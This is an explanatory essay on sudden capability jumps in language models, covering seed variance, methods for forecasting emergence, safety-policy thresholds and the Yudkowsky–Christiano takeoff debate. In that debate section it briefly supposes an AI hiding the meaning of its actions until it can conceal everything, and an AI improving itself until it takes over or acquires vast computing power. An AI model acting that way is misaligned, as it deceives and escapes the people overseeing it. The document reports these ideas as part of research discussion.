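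Averages in real experiments can also fall as models get larger. On the counting task, when Zhao and colleagues added attention heads to each layer, average accuracy fell before it rose. Accuracy among the successful runs kept rising as heads were added, but at first fewer runs succeeded.

Some thresholds are real. One-layer transformers counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but never learned to count beyond those lengths, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues take the size at which the two groups of runs first appear as the minimum capacity for a task. Finding that size requires enough runs to include a rare success.

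### The same split in larger models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, an openly available model with half a billion weights, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random numbers. They did this 80 times for each training mix and trained each copy further on news text with a share of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

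- With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero.
- With 10 percent, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25 percent or higher.
- With more than 20 percent, every run scored around 25 percent or higher.

A version with 1.5 billion weights already scored around 25 percent or higher in every run with the 10 percent mix. The smaller model's runs still split into two groups when the researchers measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (*p* < 0.001). Loss on the general training text formed one smooth hump across the 80 runs, so a lab that watched only the training loss would have seen no sign of two different outcomes.

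Guessing among four options gives 25 percent accuracy, so the main difference between the groups is whether the model gives a valid answer. Models that scored above 25 percent had also recovered some of their knowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning an answer format than about learning a subject. The 80 runs also shared nearly all their starting weights, so full training runs might vary more.

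In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. English turns "The dog that can't swim can run" into "Can the dog that can't swim run?" by moving the main verb's helper to the front. A simpler rule moves the first helper and gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The training questions fit both rules. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70 percent on test sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent and some scored zero. An average of 70 percent could mean either that every run is right 70 percent of the time or that 70 percent of the runs are always right.

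Averaging over seeds doesn't always remove a jump. In the same experiment, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80 percent when sentences that favour the English rule made up only 10 percent of a certain part of the training data.

### Locating a threshold

Averages over many questions hide differences between seeds as well. *PolyPythias* compared ten runs at each of five sizes on multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size, and only two of the 50 runs stood out. But two runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Two models with the same benchmark score may therefore have learned partly different things, and neither model's jumps would be visible in the score.

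Benchmark averages are reasonable for comparing model sizes, but finding the size at which one ability becomes learnable takes repeated training runs. If the true chance of success is 60 percent, an estimate from ten runs is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and one from 200 runs by about 3.5. Baherwani and colleagues used ten Pythia runs per size, which was enough to show that larger models learn to repeat a sequence more reliably, but not to show exactly how the chance of success grows with size. Because of cost, the largest PolyPythias model has only 410 million weights, so the direct evidence on how often identical training runs succeed comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

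## Detecting a coming jump before the capability appears

Researchers have tried to forecast jumps by looking for a quantity that changes before the ability appears. They have looked inside the network, at the training settings, in tests of the separate components and in repeated small training runs.

### Measures inside the network

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer that added two numbers and subtracted 113 if the sum reached 113. The network trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100 percent.

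The researchers then worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats each number as a position on a dial with 113 marks, so adding 20 to 100 means turning 20 marks on from mark 100, which ends at mark 7. It uses five such dials that turn at different speeds, and the answer is the number on which they all agree. This gave the researchers two *progress measures*, quantities that change smoothly before the visible jump:

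- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five dials contribute to the output. It falls as the dials start to work.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs without the dials' contribution. It rises as the network relies less on memory.

Both measures moved between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary loss stayed flat. The loss on new pairs then dropped as *weight decay*, a setting that constantly shrinks every weight, removed the memorized answers that competed with the new circuit. The circuit had therefore already formed before the jump.

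In hindsight, that is about 8,000 passes of warning. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate the measures only after taking the finished network apart to find the five speeds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also said they could not predict when the jump would come.

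*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that need no analysis of the task, though they are harder to interpret. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested a measure of this kind on grokking runs, including some with training altered to make the jump come earlier or later. The measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a follow-up test and turned out to be detecting mostly the changes to training.

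### Forecasting a known circuit

Howe had more success predicting induction heads by watching for the previous-token head, which forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds on an invented language with many repeated passages. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed level. The ability to continue repeated text jumped a median of 975 steps later, or about 15 percent of the run. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the seeds just as well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way.

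Howe used half the seeds to forecast that the jump would come 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150, and it came within that window for all 15 of the other seeds. The same rule, fixed in advance, then correctly predicted the jump in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different invented language.

The gap depends on the learning rate, though, which sets the size of each training step. Halving the rate made the gap 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the jump came at roughly 1.19 times the alarm's step. That is close to the ratio of 1.24 that Dong found between induction and the previous-token head in Pythia. Dong used such precursors to estimate arrival times in six held-out models, with a median error of 5 percent. If the 1.19 ratio held for an ability due at step 100,000, the alarm would come at about step 84,000.

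Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not learn induction, for example because their text contained no repetition. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful even without induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction could not form. Ordinary text resembles this language because the previous-token head has other uses there too. Requiring a slight early gain in copying as a second sign removed the false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

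Howe lists several obstacles to using this method on leading models. Most of the worrying abilities have no known precursor, and developers have neither repeated runs nor runs in which the ability was blocked. The method has also been tried on only one ability, in small models.

### A law fitted to the training settings

Researchers can also forecast without looking inside the network. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, from November 2025, gives a formula for the step at which induction heads begin to form:

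steps = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

*B* is the number of passages in each training batch, *C* is the number of tokens in each passage, and *e*^13.26 is about 574,000. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. With 128 passages, it gives about 1,300 steps, but each step uses eight times as much text, so the model needs nearly four times as many tokens in total. Model size made no significant difference.

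The researchers fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. When they refitted it to six training set-ups with three seeds each, it explained about 97 percent of the variation (an average R² of 0.968). When they held out a fifth of the 35 models at a time, it explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation among the held-out models.

The formula can be well off for a single model, despite fitting so well over such a wide range. Pythia was trained on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula predicts induction at about step 400. Howe found no induction in Pythia at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and a fully formed induction head at the next checkpoint. Induction therefore appeared at least a quarter later than predicted, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit the formula.

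The law gives the earliest warning of any method, since it needs only the settings, but it has several gaps:

- It gives one date for every seed. Howe's 30 runs, which shared the same settings, jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400.
- It has no term for the learning rate, which changed the timing in Howe's runs.
- It can't tell whether the head will form at all. For 16 passages of 16 tokens it gives about 37,000 steps, but in the experiments no induction head formed with passages that short.

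Whether an induction head forms also depends on the training text. In one set of runs, a tenth of the tokens had appeared earlier in the same passage. Induction heads formed only if at least 30 percent of these repeated tokens were followed by the same token as before.

The researchers could fit the law only because they had seen dozens of models go through the same jump. They can use it to predict when a known jump will happen again, but not when a new one will first happen.

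### Testing and supplying the parts

An evaluator who knows the parts of an ability can test each one separately, or supply one and measure how much performance improves. For example, a calculator can do the arithmetic in a physics problem, or a person can carry out one step of a long task.

If the success rate is the product of the parts' qualities, an evaluator can measure the quality of one part by having a person do it perfectly. Suppose three parts have quality 0.9 and the fourth 0.1. The model succeeds 7 percent of the time alone and 73 percent of the time when a person does the fourth part, and this tenfold gain shows that the fourth part was at 0.1. If two parts are at 0.1, supplying either one raises success only from 0.8 to 8 percent, while supplying both raises it to 81 percent. If the ability instead fails completely whenever any part is missing, supplying one of two missing parts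 changes nothing. The evaluator then has to try combinations, and an ability with ten parts has 45 possible pairs.

These tests can start as soon as any part can be measured, which may be long before the whole ability works. They can also show that a danger is already present, because a model that lacks only one step gives the whole ability to anyone who can do that step. They fail when combining the parts is a separate skill, as it seemed to be for some models in Steele and Katz's tests.

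### Fine-tuning as a forecast

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of one task, can supply a missing part without anyone knowing what it is. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used it in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to predict when larger models would acquire an ability that smaller ones lacked. They took 3-billion-weight checkpoints that scored at or near chance on a task and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. With more examples, the ability appeared in weaker checkpoints, meaning those with a higher pretraining loss.

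They then fitted a curve and extended it to the few examples a user might put in a prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 with 4,000 examples and at 2.1 with 400. If the required loss changes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, it would be about 1.9 with five examples. Researchers can then use a scaling law to estimate how large a model must be to reach that loss.

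Snell and colleagues checked their predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. For MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they could predict the jump from models trained with about a quarter of the compute. For a common-sense task and a grammar task, they needed about half the compute.

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. By the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 at this scale takes about five times as much compute, so the permitted error, measured in compute, was as large as the distance ahead they were predicting. Many predictions were much closer. For abilities that models already show to some degree, they note that OpenAI had made forecasts across a thousandfold difference in compute.

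They also tried a harder set of programming problems called APPS, of which even the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 percent. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no model existed to check this against.

Snell and colleagues didn't know why fine-tuning works. It might help the model learn the missing part faster, or only bring out one that the model already had. If the model lacks only an answer format, a few hundred examples may be enough. They warned that the method may work less well when a task combines many skills, which is where a forecast would be most useful for the jumps discussed here.

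Later methods mostly forecast related quantities, such as the best attainable performance or the loss, instead of the jump itself. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares many models trained with similar amounts of compute and estimates the best performance they could reach with further training. This suits safety work, which is concerned with what a determined user could achieve, but it requires some models that already show the ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2025 method that predicts a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another, at up to about 20 times the training compute, though the predicted loss still has to be translated into an ability.

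### Repeating the run

Whether a model learns an ability can depend on its random seed, as Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia, so researchers can train many small models with different seeds and track the share that succeed as size grows. One success in twenty runs at a small size is an early sign that larger models will learn the ability reliably. This method needs a test for the ability but no knowledge of its parts.

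It also takes many runs. If ten runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a chance of 5 percent or higher takes 59 failures in a row. Few developers would pay for that many runs close to the size of their largest model, so they would have to extrapolate from much smaller models.

### Three parts out of four

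All these methods depend on knowing what to look for. The internal measures and the separate tests require a list of the parts. The formula for induction heads requires many earlier examples of the jump, while fine-tuning and repeated runs at least require a test for the ability. If the list leaves out a part, such as the skill of combining the others, the evaluator may believe a model has three parts out of four when it has three out of five.

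Suppose an evaluator has correctly listed the four parts an ability needs and finds three of them at quality 0.95. The ability becomes dangerous when the model succeeds half the time. If the success rate is the product of the four qualities, the fourth part has to reach 0.58. The warning time depends on how that part develops. It might grow smoothly from 0.01 today, doubling every 1,000 training steps, or it might appear complete by chance, with the same probability at every step and an average wait of 5,000 steps.

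| | Fourth part grows smoothly | Fourth part appears by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the fourth part today | 1% | 0% |
| Score on the whole ability today | 0.9% | 0% |
| Warning from tracking the fourth part | 5,900 steps | None |
| Warning from an alarm at 10% on the whole ability | 2,300 steps | None |
| Chance of danger within 1,000 steps | About 0% | 18% |

In the smooth case, tracking the fourth part gives more than twice as much warning as waiting for the whole ability to reach 10 percent. In the chance case, no score changes before the jump, and the 18 percent risk stays the same however long the developer has waited. To keep the risk of being caught unprepared below 5 percent, the developer would need to be able to put safeguards in place within about 250 steps. In practice, the safeguards would have to be ready when the third part arrives.

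Howe's results suggest that induction is closer to the smooth case. In all 15 held-out seeds, the wait after the alarm fell within the same 300-step window. If the wait were memoryless and averaged 975 steps, only about one run in nine would have landed there. But Howe's language was full of repetition, which makes induction easy to learn, and Dong's waiting times became more random as the task got harder. An evaluator of an unfamiliar ability therefore can't assume that the last component will show signs of forming beforehand.

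### Thresholds that leave room to act

AI developers' safety policies often name a capability level at which stronger safeguards must be in place. If a developer tests only the whole ability and not its components, the score may stay near zero until shortly before that level. The threshold therefore needs a margin that covers the time between tests and the time needed to respond.

If the developer in the smooth example tests every 1,000 steps and needs 3,000 steps to install safeguards, the alarm must go off 4,000 steps early. That is four doublings early, when the fourth part is at about 3.6 percent and the whole ability at 3.1 percent. On a 100-question test, the model would then average about three right answers, and it would get none right about 4 percent of the time. A direct test of the fourth part, or a much longer test of the whole ability, would be safer. In the chance case, no margin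 on the score is enough, so the threshold has to depend on how many parts are in place.

A margin measured in compute has the same problem if tests are too far apart. If a method can detect a coming jump once training is within a fourfold increase in compute of it, a developer who tests only finished models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, could miss the warning. Testing checkpoints during the run would help. Early thresholds can also trigger for abilities that never arrive, as Howe's alarm did when it relied on the previous-token head alone.

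Anthropic has declared a capability threshold met on the basis of a forecast. The threshold, set in its safety policy, is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It applies whether the company observes such an acceleration or only anticipates it, according to *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (Playtech, 2026), an article from a Romanian technology site. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's reason, "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as opposed to what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released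 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate's range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so it couldn't show on its own whether the pace had doubled. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed.

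A forecast lets a company act before such a measurement is conclusive. Anthropic has a particular reason to want forecasts because, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, it admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had not always recognized accelerations promptly. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast that rests on a company's expectations about its own future models.

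The pace of research is also easier to forecast than an ability that depends on several components. Benchmark scores were already rising, so Anthropic could extend the trend, but scores that stay at zero give no trend. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors that unexpected capabilities may emerge during training and become apparent only after deployment, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

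## Whether one missing component can hold back and then release AI progress as a whole

Some forecasters treat the field of AI as a single capability whose components are learning algorithms, computing power, training data and broad skills such as planning. Researchers improve these components over years. If all but one were ready, supplying the last could release years of accumulated progress at once.

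The idea drew attention in 2008, when the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention helping people make the next. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

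### The missing gear argument

A *missing gear* is a small final component that suddenly makes a whole system much more capable when added. The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* also calls the argument the "one wrong number problem". Dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach the right person, just as reading two of three hidden bits doesn't help determine their parity. The page uses a separate term, *secret sauce*, for a large conceptual breakthrough. Because a missing gear can be minor, a lab that is only days ahead might find it first and gain a large lead over its competitors.

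In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees and humans share 95 percent of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet only humans developed science and industry. He called this a light suggestion of a threshold. But the lineages split long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap between the species could be the sum of many improvements.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that natural selection can't build a whole brain around one missing part, as an engineer could with a machine, because every generation has to survive with the brain it has. In the Avida experiments of Lenski and colleagues, the hardest function evolved only through simpler functions that were useful in themselves. Yudkowsky therefore asked which final changes could have had such a large effect. One candidate was the brain's ability to model and control itself. Another was a change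 in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case he would not expect AI development to show the same jump.

Progress could also speed up through a chain of improvements in which each step makes the next one easier. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that modelling other individuals led early humans to better models of themselves, which made language possible, which in turn rewarded cleverness. Farming likewise led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. In such a chain, a search at a constant rate can produce a steep rise even if no single missing component was holding back the rest.

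A smooth process can also cross a threshold. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. At *k* = 0.9994, one split leads on average to

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*),

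or about 1,700 splits, and then the chain dies out. At *k* = 1.0006, the value in Fermi's successful run, the chain keeps growing. The neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

The corresponding number for AI would be how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Fermi could measure *k* and calculated in advance that it would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57 of the reactor. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI research. Yudkowsky also accepted that the analogy is inexact, because each improvement to an AI system has to be new, whereas uranium atoms all split in the same way.

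### Christiano's reply

The best-known reply is Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated passage by passage. Christiano expects a *slow takeoff*, meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster world economic growth than any in living memory.

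He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect on growth and military power, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed.

Yudkowsky grants that a version that almost works comes before one that does, but says that this is usually irrelevant. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it almost was, but it produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

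He calls the second step invalid, because having most of the ingredients doesn't give a system most of the performance. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, contained few new ideas and still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Circumstances can also create thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what its actions meant would have reason to wait to act until it could hide everything. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because approval and other procedures cause most of the delay.

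Christiano responds to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution wasn't optimizing for the ability to do science. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he notes that evolution doesn't select for skills because they will matter generations later. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expects it to improve more steadily. An AI at the stage corresponding to a chimpanzee would be nothing like one, because its developers would have shaped it to do valuable work.

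Yudkowsky replies that this objection is a reason to set aside the example of human evolution but doesn't explain how ability grows with better design. Evolution did get from an ape to a human with relatively few genetic changes, so some small changes must improve ability across a very wide range of tasks. This is a good argument that such changes exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find one late, after everything else is in place. Yudkowsky also concedes that training large networks by gradient descent follows the smoother path somewhat more closely than evolution did.

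Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how likely a fast takeoff is. Christiano has given about a 30 percent chance to a takeoff too fast to meet his own definition of slow takeoff, and a 10 to 20 percent chance to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects.

### Uneven skills and thresholds

AI Impacts used the history of technology to assess whether *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, is likely to bring a discontinuity. Its investigation of past technologies was unfinished at the time, but it had verified about five advances worth more than ten years of progress, including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. Of these, it considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important. It then looked for reasons why AGI might be an exception and found none convincing.

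One proposed reason to expect sudden jumps is that skills develop unevenly. A machine must be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. For example, self-driving cars may be much better than drivers at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for general use, so bicycle safety might jump when they become common. AI Impacts replies that one kind of system often replaces another without a large jump. New technology also usually helps people before it replaces them, as when drivers navigate by computer. Speed is an exception, because human drivers can't use the quick reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

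Another proposed reason is the *payoff threshold*. Boats might improve gradually until one can reach the next island, at which point their value would jump. AI Impacts answers with a thought experiment in which guns now fire at 100 metres per second but would be a hundred times more useful at 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, and buyers would pay accordingly. The speed of guns might therefore jump, but their value for money would not. Nuclear weapons partly fit this pattern, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not clearly do so.

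The reply assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. If nobody knew that 500 metres per second mattered, nobody would pay extra for that speed, and the first gun to reach it would be a bargain. Fermi could calculate his threshold in advance, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

AI Impacts also considers whether AGI could start at a high level on some new measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, but nobody was trying to make aeroplanes wide. If AGI starts high on a new measure that matters, an older and broader one, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump too, and AI Impacts thinks such jumps are rare.

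### A model of the weakest part

A simple model helps separate these claims. Suppose a field's output equals the quality of its weakest component. Components A and B start at 40 and 30, and each improves by 5 a year. Component C starts at 10 in all three cases. In the first case, C improves by 10 a year. In the second and third, the field uses a poor substitute for C that improves by only 2 a year, until researchers invent a proper version in year 4. That version is already finished in the second case, at 100, but crude in the third, where it starts at 20 and improves by 10 a year.

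| Year | A | B | Output if C improves steadily | Output if C arrives finished | Output if C arrives crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 30 |
| 6 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Steady improvement of the weakest part gives steady gains. Growth slows after year 4, when B becomes the weakest part, but output never jumps.

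If C arrives finished, output rises by 34 in one year after rising by 2 a year. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of 16 years. B limits the size of the jump, because output stops at B's level of 50 even though C is at 100. If B had reached only 25 by year 4, output would have risen by 9, a discontinuity of three and a half years.

If component C is crude when it is introduced, output rises by 4 in the first year, which puts it only one year ahead of the earlier trend of 2 a year. After that, output rises by 10 a year, five times as fast as before. A new component can therefore transform a field by speeding up its progress, even if the initial jump is small.

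In this model, a large jump happens only if one component is absent or stuck, its first good version is very good, and the other components are already far ahead. Improving A and B adds nothing to output while C is the weakest part, but they can still improve if they have other uses, as the previous-token head does in a language model. Video games, for example, paid for faster graphics chips long before anyone trained large language models on them.

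In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that computing hardware had advanced far ahead of AI theory in this way. A processor performs billions of steps a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so the right algorithm could suddenly bring high-grade thinking to computer speed. He also imagined an AI that improves itself slowly until it takes over or rents thousands of times as much computing power. In that case, the component that arrives suddenly would be computing power rather than the algorithm.

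Christiano's argument implies that this situation rarely lasts. If investors can see that C limits output, they move money from A and B to C, and crude versions of C appear early. AI Impacts also doubts that developers would leave a cheap gain from extra hardware unused for long. The argument is weaker where nobody can tell which component is the weakest, or where more money wouldn't speed up its invention.

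People can also supply a component that AI lacks. Suppose AI does its share of research 100 times as fast as people do, people do the rest at their usual speed, and the steps happen one after another. If AI does 90 percent of the work, people's share takes 10 percent of the original time and AI's share takes 0.9 percent, so research goes about 9 times as fast.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research compared with people alone |
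|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

If AI takes over the last tasks one by one, research speeds up in stages. If a single missing skill blocks the last 10 percent of tasks, acquiring it immediately makes research 11 times as fast. Uneven skills could therefore lead to years of gradual gains followed by a jump. The jump would be smaller if something outside AI then limited progress, such as the time experiments take or the approval process in Yudkowsky's vaccine example.

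### Whether research moves in small steps

In a recent version of the argument, the missing component is a whole algorithm. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that today's language models lack an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units that learn from an essentially random start, and its whole design must fit into a small genome. The same brain, without modification, invented farming, science and rockets. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

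Byrnes thinks that once the missing algorithm is discovered, going from the first impressive results to AI that surpasses people in nearly everything might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. Training might need only one gaming graphics card. In the weakest-link model, the algorithm would arrive nearly finished and the hardware would already far exceed what it needs, so Byrnes expects a sudden change even if AI doesn't improve itself.

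He admits that valuable inventions rarely arrive years later than they could have, and he names wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin among the exceptions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis as a mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. That example is out of date, because a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026, but the problem had been open for more than 160 years, so it still shows that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery.

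The cortex shows that a general learning algorithm exists, but not that 30 person-years would be enough to perfect one, or that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route. AI Impacts adds that few of the many simple things people have invented caused large jumps. Byrnes thinks language models will never run large projects such as founding a billion-dollar company without human help, and expects events to settle this fairly soon.

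A dispute about how researchers search for better designs underlies these claims. Gradient descent moves through a continuous space, where any setting of a network's weights has neighbours that differ slightly. Inventors have no equivalent of the weights to adjust, and nobody arrived at the aeroplane by gradually altering carriages or at the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT. On this view, researchers have to leap between designs, and the next leap might be very large.

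The evidence from training already weakens the contrast, because gradient descent can stay on a plateau for a long time even though it searches a continuous space. There are also good reasons to think that leaps in design often produce only small gains in performance. A new kind of technology usually starts out worse than the old one. Its inventors improve it out of public view, and buyers switch when it becomes slightly better. The cars of 1910, for example, were a new kind of technology but only a little better than horses.

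Transformers are a similar case. They replaced an earlier kind of network for text, but researchers had introduced attention three years before and had developed other pieces separately. Graphs of the best language-model loss show no clear jump when transformers arrived. At most, the loss began to fall faster.

Small contributions add up too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 innovations cut the training time fifteenfold, an average speedup of about 14 percent each. They changed almost every part of the process, from the attention layers to the number format. AI agents now contribute too, and METR's *Notes* include an April 2026 analysis of which improvements came from people and which from agents.

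Progress is smoother when it comes from many small contributions than from one large one. Suppose 100 projects each have a 10 percent chance a year of adding one point to a field's performance. The average gain is 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a single project has a 10 percent chance of adding 100 points, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is 30. A neural network has relatively few distinct components, but AI developers also improve chips, software, data and training methods, so the first case may describe the field better than the second.

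Having many components smooths progress when their contributions add up, or when they multiply and progress is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but not when the weakest component determines the output. In that case, any one of a hundred components can be the bottleneck, and improvements to the other ninety-nine stay hidden until someone fixes it. The smoothing therefore depends on how well strength in one component can make up for weakness in another.

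### What the trends show

METR tracks the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 along a smooth trend. The measurement depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes, and for most tasks longer than eight hours, METR estimated how long people would need instead of timing them.

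Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

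A single step would not produce such a result, but the total gain is large. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and, at the old rate, would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If the old and new tasks are comparable, the field has moved about 13 months ahead of its earlier trend in 20 months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the break more formally, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and comparing how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was the pattern already described for Epoch's index, a slight jump and then a slope two to three times as steep once reasoning models arrived. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish a sharp break.

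This is the best candidate in the record for a new component that changed the field, and it resembles the crude version of C in the table. But several changes happened at once, including more computing power used to answer each question and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so Epoch can't attribute the acceleration to any one of them. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three cover mostly mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so the change may be narrower than it looks.

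More recent gains on Epoch's index have also been modest when measured in years of progress. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, that 5-point gain is about four months of progress. The trend line was at 162 in June and would have reached about 168 by November, so the new record was about five months ahead of the trend. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of 140 points.

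In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's published record that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. A new method could explain the acceleration, but so could many small improvements found faster with AI's help. The record covers only OpenAI and measures loss on the company's own code, so it doesn't show whether the whole field has changed.

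The debate over Anthropic's progress shows how hard it can be to tell a one-time jump in capability from a lasting increase in the rate of growth. thezvi notes that the company's public models alone could support the view that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. That view does not hold once the unreleased models are included, because they continue along a steeper line. Without them, an outside observer could have mistaken faster growth for a single jump caused by adding a missing component.

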